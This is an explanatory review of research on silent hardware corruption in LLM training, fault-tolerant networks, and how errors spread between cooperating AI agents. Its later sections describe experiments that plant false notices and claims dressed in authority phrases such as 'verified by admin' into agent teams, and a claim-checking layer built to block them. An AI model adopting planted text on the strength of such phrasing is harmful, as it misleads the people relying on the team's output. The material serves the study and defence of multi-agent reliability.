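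Developers usually reduce the damage from corrupted gradients by clipping, which scales down the whole gradient whenever its size exceeds a limit. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that clipping prevented the worst effects, such as a complete halt in learning. But if the gradient's size becomes infinite, clipping multiplies every number in it by zero. They note that one faulty replica in a large cluster could waste a whole step's work by thousands of GPUs this way. They did not observe this because their experiments used a single GPU.

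Silent corruption is no longer rare in large training runs. Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six of the interruptions in Llama 3's training to it. On the 32,000-GPU cluster, numerical problems, including silent corruption, caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

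### What silent corruption does to a model

Many engineers expect training to absorb such errors because it is noisy, each step changes the model only slightly, and later steps can correct earlier ones. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They trained identical models on each faulty server and on a healthy one. Their software made healthy servers produce identical results on every run, so any difference came from the fault.

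Early in training a new model, the faults hardly affected the loss, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the actual text, but the weights drifted steadily away from those on the healthy server. Shuffling the training data also leads to different weights, so the drift alone is not evidence of damage. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most of the faulty servers, although some servers made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the paths then separate on their own.

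The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on question-answering tasks. Training on most of the faulty servers changed its answers no more than reordering the training data did. But on one task, the model trained on one faulty server got every question wrong, while the model trained on the healthy server scored 91%. The failed model's loss had jumped near the end of training. Similar jumps on other servers happened early enough for those models to recover during the remaining training.

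In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied permanent defects, which can corrupt a run repeatedly. They simulated the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU to find which wrong numbers its defects produce, then inserted those errors into 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of them faulty. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a model that predicted text as well as one trained without faults.

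Some runs did much worse than the average. The researchers measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without faults, perplexity was 28.5. With a fault at every step in FP16, a common 16-bit number format, the median was still 28.6, but in the worst 5% of runs it was 192 or more. Those runs had finished training and produced a model, so an operator would have found the damage only by testing the model.

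The number format affected how often failures crashed a run and how often they damaged the model without warning. With FP16, 16.7% of the smaller model's runs crashed and 11.0% finished with a noticeably different perplexity. With an 8-bit format, 41.9% crashed, which lost more work, but only 0.5% finished with a noticeably different perplexity.

The damage from hardware faults depends heavily on how often they occur. Tyagi and colleagues found no measurable effect on perplexity when faults occurred in 1% of steps or fewer. In one experiment by Altenbernd and colleagues, a fault at every step raised the loss from 4.30 to 7.38, one in every ten steps raised it to 4.77, and one in every thousand left it unchanged. Both teams used much higher fault rates than real clusters experience, so the damage they measured is possible with bad hardware but not typical.

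However, a model with a normal loss may still be damaged. In the permanent-fault experiments, some models with nearly normal perplexity scored lower on separate language tests. This is a reason to test models directly, although the comparison covered only two such tests.

The two teams disagree about which calculations are most sensitive to faults. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradients. Altenbernd and colleagues found lasting harm almost entirely from faults in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that forward-pass faults were harmful too, while faults in the final gradients did little damage because averaging over 16 GPUs diluted them. The results may differ because Altenbernd's team flipped chosen bits in short runs on one GPU, while Tyagi's team replayed simulated defects through whole runs.

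### Finding the faulty chip

Training software commonly skips a step if the loss is infinite or undefined. This check catches the most extreme errors but misses wrong numbers that look ordinary. Ma and colleagues tried adding checksums to the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation, but the checksums did not reliably detect corruption on their faulty servers.

Doing the same calculation twice is more dependable. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one replica that repeats the work of a different regular replica at each step, so that software can compare the two gradients. With 1,000 replicas, this would add about 0.1% more computation but check each replica only once every 1,000 steps, so it could miss an occasional fault for a long time. Meta instead runs a fixed training job on individual servers and looks for any whose results differ from the rest.

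Repeating only suspicious steps takes less computation. Altenbernd and colleagues track the size of the changes to the weights and recompute a step when that size jumps. They tested this on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, inserting a fault about once every 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the faults raised the smallest model's loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. With recomputation, the loss returned to 3.50, and the larger models also recovered. Checking every step slowed training by about 1%.

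The test favored the method because the researchers chose faults with large effects and switched them off during the recomputation. A real chip could repeat its mistake, in which case the second result would match the first and the error would go undetected. The method would also miss corruption too small to cause a jump.

### How many neurons a network can lose

Hardware faults can also occur while a trained model is running. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. Networks usually have more neurons than their task requires, which suggests that they can lose some without harm. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) calculates how many they can lose.

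A network can tolerate damage only if it is more accurate than it needs to be. Suppose an application can accept an output error of 0.1, and the undamaged network is never off by more than 0.03. Damage can then add up to 0.07. In a network with one layer, each neuron sends a value between 0 and 1, so a neuron that stops changes the output by at most the weight on its connection to the output. The number of neurons that can safely stop is therefore at most:

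(allowed error − existing error) / largest weight

If the largest weight is 0.005, the network can tolerate losing any 14 neurons. At 0.02, it can tolerate losing only three, and at 0.1, losing even one may be too much. Adding neurons helps only if it spreads the computation more evenly, so that no single weight is large.

In a network with several layers, an error passes through all the later layers on its way to the output. Let f be the number of faulty neurons in a layer and C the largest value a neuron can send. The faults in that layer can change the output by at most:

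f × C × (largest weight into the output) × (K × w × n for each later layer, multiplied together)

Each later layer magnifies the error if K × w × n is more than 1 and shrinks it if it is less, where n is the number of working neurons in the layer, w is the largest weight leading into it, and K is the steepest slope of its neurons' activation function. The total damage is the sum of the damage from each layer that contains faults.

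One example is a two-layer network with 100 neurons in the second layer, where C is 1, K is 0.25, and the largest weights are 0.1 into the second layer and 0.01 into the output. A fault in the second layer can change the output by 0.01, and a fault in the first layer can change it by 0.025. With an error margin of 0.07, the network can tolerate six faults in the second layer but only two in the first. Whether the network keeps working therefore depends on which layer the faults are in as well as how many there are.

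The bound also depends on how a neuron fails. A neuron that stops working sends 0, but one that malfunctions may send any value up to C. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that if C has no limit, no network can tolerate even one such neuron, however many spare neurons it has. Computers store these values in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. Flipping a single exponent bit can turn 3.141 into 3,248. In the bit-flipping experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect.

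These worst-case limits assume that the most important neurons fail on the least favorable input. Random damage would usually do less harm. The theorem also covers only activation functions with bounded output, which excludes those in most current language models. It shows what makes a network vulnerable, but an operator cannot use it to predict how many faults a particular language model will survive.

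### Training models to expect faults

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, asked whether a language model can learn to work on unreliable hardware. Chips use less energy at lower voltages but make more errors. The researchers envision a chip that detects its own arithmetic errors, using low-overhead extra digits carried through each calculation, and discards the affected products instead of correcting them. An error of any size then becomes a missing contribution. In the terms of the 2017 theorem, the chip turns neurons that send arbitrary values into neurons that partly stop.

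The team simulated this chip on ordinary GPUs. Their software set random blocks of four numbers to zero in the model's main matrix multiplications, which account for more than 99% of the arithmetic in large models. Each block had the same probability p of failing, which ranged from 0 to 20% across experiments, and the pattern of failures changed for every piece of text. All other operations were free of faults. They trained thousands of models with between 8 million and 930 million weights, and tested each at the fault rate it was trained at.

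To express the cost of the faults, they defined an effective model size, written η. A model with N weights, trained and run with faults, has the effective size of the fault-free model that reaches the same loss with the same amount of training data:

loss(no faults, η, data) = loss(fault rate p, N, data)

For example, if a model with 100 million weights performs as well on faulty hardware as a 60-million-weight model does on perfect hardware, η / N is 0.6. The other 40% of its capacity compensates for the faults.

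The main finding concerns how η / N changes with size. If models protected themselves only by storing several copies of the same information, larger models would need ever more copies, and the useful fraction would shrink toward zero. The measured fraction did fall at first, but beyond a certain size it began to rise. The fitted curve is:

ln(η / N) = −a − b × n + c × n²

Here n is the logarithm of the model's size, and a, b and c depend on the fault rate. The last term makes the curve turn upward. McCourt and colleagues interpret this rise as a sign that the models had learned something like a "good" error-correcting code, which spreads information efficiently enough that redundancy stays a fixed fraction of the whole. Von Neumann's repeated triplication, by contrast, needed more and more parts for every useful one as the computation grew longer. The researchers infer the code from the curve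 and have not yet found it inside a model.

The curve describes models with unlimited training data, which no experiment can provide. The researchers estimated how much each model would gain from more data and subtracted that amount. They had only short training runs for the six largest sizes, so the correction relies most on extrapolation at those sizes, where the rise appears. They argue that the rise does not depend on the exact formula for size, because it is still visible in the individual corrected results. Training with faults also requires more data to reach the same result, and the extra amount grows with the fault rate.

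Whether the rise would continue in commercial models, which are at least 100 times larger, depends on how much, if at all, faults raise the minimum loss, which the experiments could not measure. Even an infinitely large model has some minimum loss, because text is never completely predictable. Suppose no model on faulty hardware, however large, could do better than a fault-free model with 10 billion weights. A model on that hardware with 100 billion weights would then have a useful fraction of at most 10%, and one with a trillion weights at most 1%, so the fraction would approach zero as models grew. If faults leave the minimum almost unchanged, the fraction could instead level off near 1, which McCourt and colleagues call saturation.

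Both outcomes fit the data, because even the largest models in the study were still far from their minimum loss. The researchers suspect that a low fault rate leads to saturation and a high one to collapse. They estimate that testing this directly would take about 100 million GPU-hours, compared with the 40,000 they used, and propose starting with experiments on simpler data, which need less compute. The simulated faults were also independent, and the chip detected every one, whereas real hardware may miss some.

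### Are large networks fault-tolerant by nature?

McCourt and colleagues also ran models trained without faults on the same simulated hardware, and their performance fell as soon as faults appeared. Above a certain fault rate, those trained on more data did worse than those trained on less. Models trained with faults lost almost no performance until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in their training. Both kinds of model had the same design and the same number of spare weights, so the difference came from the training.

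A likely reason for the fragility is that ordinary language models depend heavily on a few exceptionally large weights. This agrees with the 2017 theorem, in which the largest weight limits how many failures a network can tolerate. Earlier research also found that related outsized values become more common with longer training. Training with random faults discourages dependence on a few weights, because any part of the calculation may be missing at any time.

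Size alone does not appear to make models more resistant to hardware faults. An earlier study that Altenbernd and colleagues cite found that larger language models withstood random bit flips no better than smaller ones. In experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, 13.8% of the larger model's FP16 runs finished with a changed perplexity, compared with 11.0% for the smaller model. They compared only two small models, which is too few to establish a trend.

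The claim is more true of training than of finished models. During training, if a fault is rare and its effect is small, thousands of correct steps follow it and move the model back toward good predictions. A finished model no longer updates its weights, so it has to produce a usable answer while the fault is present.

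## How one agent's mistake spreads to others

A mistake cascades from one agent to others through the messages they exchange. How far it spreads depends on how many agents receive the wrong message and how likely each one is to accept it. This differs from agents failing together because they share a weakness, which can happen without any contact.

### A simple model of spread

The uptake probability, u, is the chance that an agent receiving a wrong input adopts it instead of correcting or rejecting it. If each misled agent sends its output to k others, the average number of agents it newly misleads is:

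R = u × k

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads with the reproduction number, R. For errors, R is the average number of agents that one misled agent directly misleads. Suppose every agent's output goes to four others, and each recipient accepts an error with probability 0.2. R is then 0.8. The first misled agent misleads 0.8 others on average, those mislead 0.64 more, and the numbers keep shrinking. The average total, counting the first agent, is 1 / (1 − R), or five agents. If the probability is 0.3 instead, R is 1.2, and each round of messages misleads more agents on average than the last.

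| Rounds of messages | Newly misled agents, R = 0.8 | Total so far, R = 0.8 | Newly misled agents, R = 1.2 | Total so far, R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 4.95 | 38 | 225 |

Individual runs differ widely from these averages. When R is 0.8, all four of the first agent's receivers reject the error 41% of the time, and a minority of larger cascades brings the average up to five. When R is 1.2, about 60% of cascades die out by chance, and the other 40% keep growing as long as there are new agents to mislead. So an operator who has seen a few mistakes die out can't conclude that the next one will too.

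R reaches 1 at an uptake probability of 25% with four receivers and 10% with ten. Halving the number of agents that read a message lowers R by as much as halving the chance that each one accepts it.

### Small teams and loops

The model assumes that there are always new agents to mislead, that each one receives the error from a single sender, and that all have the same uptake probability. It also assumes that each misled agent passes the error on only once.

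In a small team, an error soon has few agents left to mislead. In a team of five where everyone reads everyone else's messages, an uptake probability of 0.2 misleads an average of 2.3 agents in total. The average would be five if every wrong message went to an agent that didn't already hold the error, but many don't. Raising the uptake probability to 0.3 increases the average only to 3.1, with no runaway growth.

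Loops make errors spread further because agents often reread a shared conversation every round, so one that rejects an error may soon see it again. If an agent has an independent 20% chance of adopting the error at each reading, it has a 67% chance of adopting it within five rounds and an 89% chance within ten. Unless something removes the error, every agent eventually adopts it, however low the chance per reading, so an R below 1 calculated from a single round does not mean that the error will stop spreading.

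### Repeated exposure and the connection matrix

A model by Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, allows for both repeated exposure and correction. It gives each agent a probability s of holding a particular error, and updates that probability after every round:

new s = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × (chance that at least one message misleads the agent)

Here δ is the chance that a misled agent drops the error during a round, and β is the chance that a message from one misled sender convinces one reader. If m senders all hold the error, the chance that at least one of them convinces the reader is 1 − (1 − β)^m. The researchers estimated β at 0.37 in a team where every agent read all the others. With that value, one misled sender would convince a reader 37% of the time, and four would do so 84% of the time.

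The connection matrix is a grid of ones and zeros that records which agents read which. Its spectral radius, ρ, measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step. If every agent reads k others, ρ is simply k. According to the model, a rare error tends to grow if:

β × ρ > δ

The ratio βρ / δ corresponds to R. A misled agent holds the error for an average of 1 / δ rounds and exposes about ρ readers to it in each round. Xie and colleagues estimated β = 0.26, ρ = 3 and δ = 0.10 for a four-agent team built with AutoGen, a toolkit for group conversations between agents. The ratio was therefore 7.8, far above 1, and the error reached an average of 76% of the team by the end of the run.

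The test fails for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. Routes through a chain never branch or return, so ρ is zero and the error should not grow at all. Yet in Xie and colleagues' chain of five agents, coverage (the average share of agents holding the error) reached 92%. An error can reach the end of a short chain without multiplying. If each agent has one reader and β is 0.92, as estimated, R is also below 1, but the error would pass through about 12 agents on average before it stopped, and this chain had only five. Xie and colleagues describe their criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

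The model's curves matched the measured coverage to within about 7 percentage points, but this is weak evidence that the model is right, because the researchers adjusted two numbers to fit four data points for each network. The planted item was also a meaningless random codeword, so the test measured whether agents copied a string of characters, not whether they believed a claim. When the researchers fitted the same model to runs with false claims, the typical error was about 17 percentage points.

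### How far one planted error travels

Xie and colleagues compared six existing toolkits by building teams of three or four agents with each. To start every run with the same mistake, they included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as affected if its output repeated the notice or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it.

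In five of the six toolkits, the error reached every agent in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, it reached 89% on average. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread. However, the false instruction concerned a project detail that no model could know from its training, so the agents had little reason to doubt it. The result is weaker evidence about the spread of claims that agents could recognize as wrong.

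How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two teams that worked through a coordinating agent, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time, as agents build more work on them. As evidence, they count the rounds that contained the error before someone intervened. This count rose from 1.0 when the intervention came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6. But a later intervention would produce a higher count almost by definition. To show that late corrections are harder, they would need to measure how often those corrections succeed.

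The researchers' remedy was software that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that the record supports, returns claims that contradict it, and either labels or investigates the rest. The researchers tested it with planted false claims on three toolkits. Across all the settings, the final output was free of the error in an average of 89% of runs in the fastest mode and 94% in the strictest. The paper's summary presents the 89% average as a minimum, but in one setting the fastest mode kept the error out of only 58% of runs. The strictest mode used about 58,000 tokens for each usable result, compared with 21,000 for the fastest.

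The layer worked by lowering uptake. In the AutoGen team, the estimate of β fell from 0.26 to 0.05, and final coverage fell from 76% to 17% in the fastest mode and 8% in the strictest. But β × ρ was still greater than δ, so by the researchers' criterion the error would have kept spreading if the run had gone on. The layer slowed the cascade enough for the task to finish first. It also checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and many real tasks have no such reference.

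### Chains in which errors shrink

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors usually faded as agents passed their work along. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question, and each later agent received the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own version. They planted no errors in the main experiment, so it measured mistakes the models made themselves.

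Software split the 1,250 answers into individual claims and gave each a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means less factual support. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in chains of three, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two.

The researchers also matched claims between consecutive answers to see what had happened to each one.

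| What happened to the claim at the next agent | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Wrong claim corrected | 35.2% |
| Wrong claim kept | 21.3% |
| Wrong claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Claim deleted | 11.4% |
| Wrong claim made worse | 7.3% |
| Correct claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Claim changed into a different one | 1.6% |

The next agent kept or worsened about 29% of the claims, or 48% counting those it only weakened. Each answer had one immediate successor, so these shares correspond very roughly to an R between 0.3 and 0.5, at which errors die out. The share of errors that became worse fell from 8.9% at the first handover to 5.6% at the second.

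### Can the score be trusted?

The order of the models could also explain the fall in the score. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position in the chain, which means that GPT-5.3 was always first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. If LLaMA writes more cautious answers in any position, the score would fall at the third position even if no agent corrected anything.

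Jamshidi and colleagues also ran chains of three in other orders, which helps separate the two explanations. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, but 0.33 to 0.34 when it went last. Since the model was the same, reading earlier answers seems to have lowered its score. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.26 to 0.27, so the choice of last model mattered about as much.

The score is harder to interpret. It combines a language model's judgment of each claim with a measure of how closely the claim resembles a list of reference facts. A claim with one wrong date can closely resemble the fact it contradicts. Even a claim identical to a reference fact would score above zero under the similarity formula, so a score of 0.272 doesn't mean 27% of claims were false. The researchers say they tuned the score against labeled claims but give no figure for its agreement with human raters.

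Changing the scoring method also changed the result. Scoring involves splitting answers into claims, which the agents never see, but leaving this step out raised the final score from 0.272 to 0.338. That change is nearly half as large as the improvement the researchers attribute to the chain. The paper also gives inconsistent scores for a comparison method in which one agent consults retrieved documents, 0.333 in one place and 0.352 in another.

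By a separate measure of factual accuracy, the extra agents made the answers slightly worse. The score fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the chains of three, while a single agent working alone scored 0.792. The two measures may conflict because an agent that removes doubtful claims lowers the hallucination score but may also remove correct details. The experiment is therefore good evidence that later agents do not simply copy what they receive, but not that a chain produces more accurate answers.

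### Predicting spread from each agent's behavior

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how each agent responds to wrong inputs, rather than assuming a single uptake probability for all agents. They then combine the measurements to predict what the whole team will do. They call the method REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

The measurements come from pairs of runs on the same question, one normal and one with a planted error. A language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, with separate scores for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance. REPA uses many such pairs to estimate how incoming messages combine to change an agent's input, and how much of that change appears in its output.

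Suppose a writing agent passes on 80% of a change in its input. Two checking agents read its work and each pass on half of the change they receive, and an editor's final answer reflects 40% of the change from each checker. The change reaches the final answer at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 of its original size along each route, or 0.32 along both combined. REPA does the same calculation with matrices, because one kind of error can turn into another on the way. It treats each round of a feedback loop as a separate step, so every route ends. This method suits small teams and one-way chains, where R and the connection-matrix test are least reliable.

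Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require facts from several documents. They used three Qwen models, with 9 billion, 14 billion and 122 billion weights, in six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, repeated feedback, and a mesh. After fitting REPA on one set of questions, they used it to rank conditions in a separate set by how strongly an error would change the final answer. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one without using information about the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

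REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A designer could use such predictions to decide which workflow to test first, but not to estimate how often it will fail.

The comparison with direct regression may also favor REPA. The regression fitted one formula to all cases, whether one agent or the whole team received the error. REPA's calculation included which agents had received it, which is very useful information because errors given to the whole team did far more damage. A regression with a separate formula for each case would show how much of REPA's advantage comes from modeling the agents.

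The scores behind the 0.84 are also open to doubt because the language model that produced them was given information about the planted error, although it was instructed not to treat this as evidence. Yu and colleagues later checked a different scoring method, which agreed well with two stronger models on factual errors and moderately on hallucination, but they state that this does not validate the earlier scores. Direct regression used the same scores for the initial and final changes, so the problem casts more doubt on the 0.84 than on REPA's lead.

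### Finding the agent to repair

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a version of REPA could find a broken agent. This is difficult because one faulty agent makes the outputs of later agents look abnormal too. REPA subtracts the part of each agent's decline that earlier agents account for, then picks the agent with the largest remainder.

In one test, the researchers disabled the first agent by having it return a placeholder instead of an answer. REPA identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. In a separate recovery test with the 14-billion-weight model, they disabled one or two agents and let each method restore one. Accuracy was about 17% with the faults and 31% after REPA's repair, almost the same as the healthy teams' 32%.

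The recovery test involved missing work, which is easier to recognize than a plausible wrong answer. REPA also needed a healthy run of the same question for comparison. Developers can arrange one when testing a change to a prompt, but an operator investigating a new customer request may not have one. The result is promising for diagnosing broken components, but it does not show whether REPA can trace a plausible wrong answer to its source.

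### Do agents accept wrong messages uncritically?

Some researchers argue that agents tend to accept whatever other agents tell them. Reid and colleagues list six main ways that teams of agents fail. One is conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that more capable models are more prone to this bias.

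Bajaj and colleagues had four agents judge invented credit applications in turn, each in a different role, such as regulator or risk manager. When the agents used models with 70 billion weights or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Agents using small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors.

All four agents used the same model, so they might have reached near-total agreement separately, without copying one another. Changing the order of the agents shifted the approval rate by 14 percentage points even for a 70-billion-weight model, so earlier judgments did influence later ones. But this doesn't measure how much of the agreement came from that influence. The researchers also tested only a few large models, all from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about how capability affects conformity in current systems.

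Other experiments found that agents corrected many errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, the next agent corrected 35% of claims, although that figure depends on the disputed score. Yu and colleagues measured the accuracy of final answers, which is easier to judge. An error planted in one agent's input lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average across the six workflows. Most of these errors either were countered along the way or had little effect on the answer.

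Much of the disagreement is probably due to the different kinds of error. A model that knows how photosynthesis works can recognize a false statement about it, but it doesn't know where a company keeps its data. The agents' instructions also differed. Those in *Hallucination Cascade* were told to improve an earlier answer, while most of those in *From Spark to Fire* had to build on earlier work to complete the next stage of a project.

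An agent that can detect an error may still not act on it, as when agents ignored evidence in Wang and colleagues' failed runs. That sample leaves out runs in which agents caught the mistake and succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents correct mistakes in general. The best way to measure how often a system's particular agents accept errors in the messages they receive is to plant harmless test errors and count how many survive each handover.

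### What raises or lowers uptake

**Confidence and authority.** Xie and colleagues sent agents the same kinds of false claim in different wording. When stated plainly, the claims reached the final output in at most 12% of runs in almost every setting, though the rate was as high as 47% for one toolkit on logic and calculation problems. When the claims included phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", they reached the final output in 85% to 100% of runs for five of the six toolkits and 32% to 52% for the other. Asking agents to review their own output helped little. In three teams whose agents did this, 94% to 99% of runs with the authoritative wording still ended in error.

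The phrases were deliberate, but accidental errors can gain similar authority when an agent summarizes a guess as an established finding. Hedging does not always help. In the credit experiment, describing a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable" raised denials by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data, because the next agent treated the hedge as a sign of danger.

Seeing an error more often gives an agent more chances to adopt it, but formulas that treat each exposure as an independent chance may overstate the effect. Suppose half the agents in a system recognize a claim as false and always reject it, while the other half always accept it. Average uptake is 50% after the first exposure. Treating exposures as independent predicts 94% after four, but uptake stays at 50% because the same agents reject the claim every time. Measuring uptake after one, two and four exposures would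 show how well the independence assumption fits a given system.

Repetition may have a larger effect when the messages come from different agents, because agreement looks like confirmation. Bajaj and colleagues argue that agents treat earlier agreement as evidence of something they have missed. This inference is reasonable if the earlier agents worked independently, but agents that copied a mistake add no evidence for it. An experimenter could separate the effect of agreement from that of repetition by comparing one agent making a claim three times with three agents each making it once. Labeling each claim with its original source would let the receiver see when several messages came from the same place.

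**Access to original sources.** An agent that receives only a summary is unlikely to find a mistake in it, especially if the summary concerns private data. An agent that also has the original document can compare the two. Experiments by Yu and colleagues indirectly support this. When the whole team received material containing an error, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, compared with 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the same error. In the second case, other agents still had an uncorrupted version. The larger loss may also reflect the number of agents exposed, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the source.

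Retrieved evidence can improve a team's answers even when no errors have been planted. When Yu and colleagues gave evidence to a single agent that REPA had selected, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points and token use rose by 16%. Giving the evidence to every agent was more accurate for two of the three models but used far more tokens.

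## How the arrangement of agents changes the error rate

The arrangement of agents determines whether they can correct each other's mistakes. When several agents do the same task, they can compare answers to expose a wrong one, or outvote it. Agents that each do a different part of a task have no second answer to compare, and an uncaught error in any part can spoil the result.

### Same task or different subtasks

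Suppose three agents each err 10% of the time, independently of one another. If all three answer the same yes-or-no question and take a majority vote, the result is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each writes one section of a report, and one bad section ruins the whole, the report fails 27.1% of the time. For n agents with separate subtasks and an error rate of p each:

failure rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most n × p

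Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a single-author preprint, states this as a theorem: n independent subtasks raise the failure rate at most n-fold. The theorem also covers an orchestrator that reads every agent's output and catches a share d of the errors:

failure rate = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))^n, which is at most n × p × (1 − d)

| Three agents, each with a 10% error rate | Failure rate of the team |
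|---|---|
| Same question, majority vote | 2.8% |
| Different subtasks, no check | 27.1% |
| Different subtasks, orchestrator catches half the errors | 14.3% |
| Different subtasks, orchestrator catches 90% of the errors | 3.0% |

The formula assumes that the orchestrator catches errors at the same rate on every subtask, repairs whatever it catches, and adds no mistakes of its own.

The n-fold increase is relative to one agent doing one subtask. A single agent that wrote all three sections of the report would also have three chances to err, so at the same error rate per section it would fail 27.1% of the time too. Dividing the work therefore does not by itself raise the failure rate, but it does if information gets lost between agents or if each agent is as likely to fail on its part as one agent would be on the whole. Dividing the work can lower the failure rate if the smaller parts are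 easier or if someone checks them.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

Which of these effects is larger depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements using the same prompts and tools. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly released in 2025.

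In one arrangement, a single agent worked alone. In the independent arrangement, three agents worked without contact and software joined their outputs. In the decentralized arrangement, three agents debated for three rounds to reach a consensus. In the centralized arrangement, an orchestrator directed three agents for up to five rounds and combined their results. A hybrid arrangement added some direct communication between the orchestrator's agents.

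| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft, a building game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −6.5% | −19.2% |

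The last three columns show the change relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all tasks and team arrangements was −0.3%.

Judging from the logs, financial analysis and planning seem to have come out so differently because the financial questions were easier to divide among agents. Three agents can research the news, regulatory filings and operational effects of a merger at the same time, while a single agent had to take them in turn and covered less. In the planning task, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. Only the third agent in the centralized team did necessary work. The first was assigned to research the recipe, although the lookup was instant, and the second to check the inventory, which every agent could already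 see.

Kim, Gu and colleagues state that every arrangement had the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so that a team could not score higher just by doing more work. Other figures in the paper conflict with this. The single agent and the centralized team had nearly equal average success rates, 46.6% and 46.3%, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, extra computation may explain part of the gain on financial analysis, and the teams did worse on planning despite using more tokens.

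### What the 17.2-fold figure measures

The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for a centralized team. Both figures are too large to be ratios of average task error rates. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have an error rate only 1.87 times as high. Readers commonly take the figures as ratios of task error rates, and Banu defines them that way, while warning that they are not direct estimates of the quantities in the theorem.

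The actual ratio follows from the average success rates. The independent arrangement succeeded 37.0% of the time and the single agent 46.6%:

(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Ratio of task error rates | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
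| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of task error rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, though by these averages only the independent arrangement falls in that range. The averages seem to exclude software repair and command-line tasks, because the single agent's mean over the other four benchmarks is exactly 46.6%. With all six benchmarks included, the ratio for independent agents is about 1.14.

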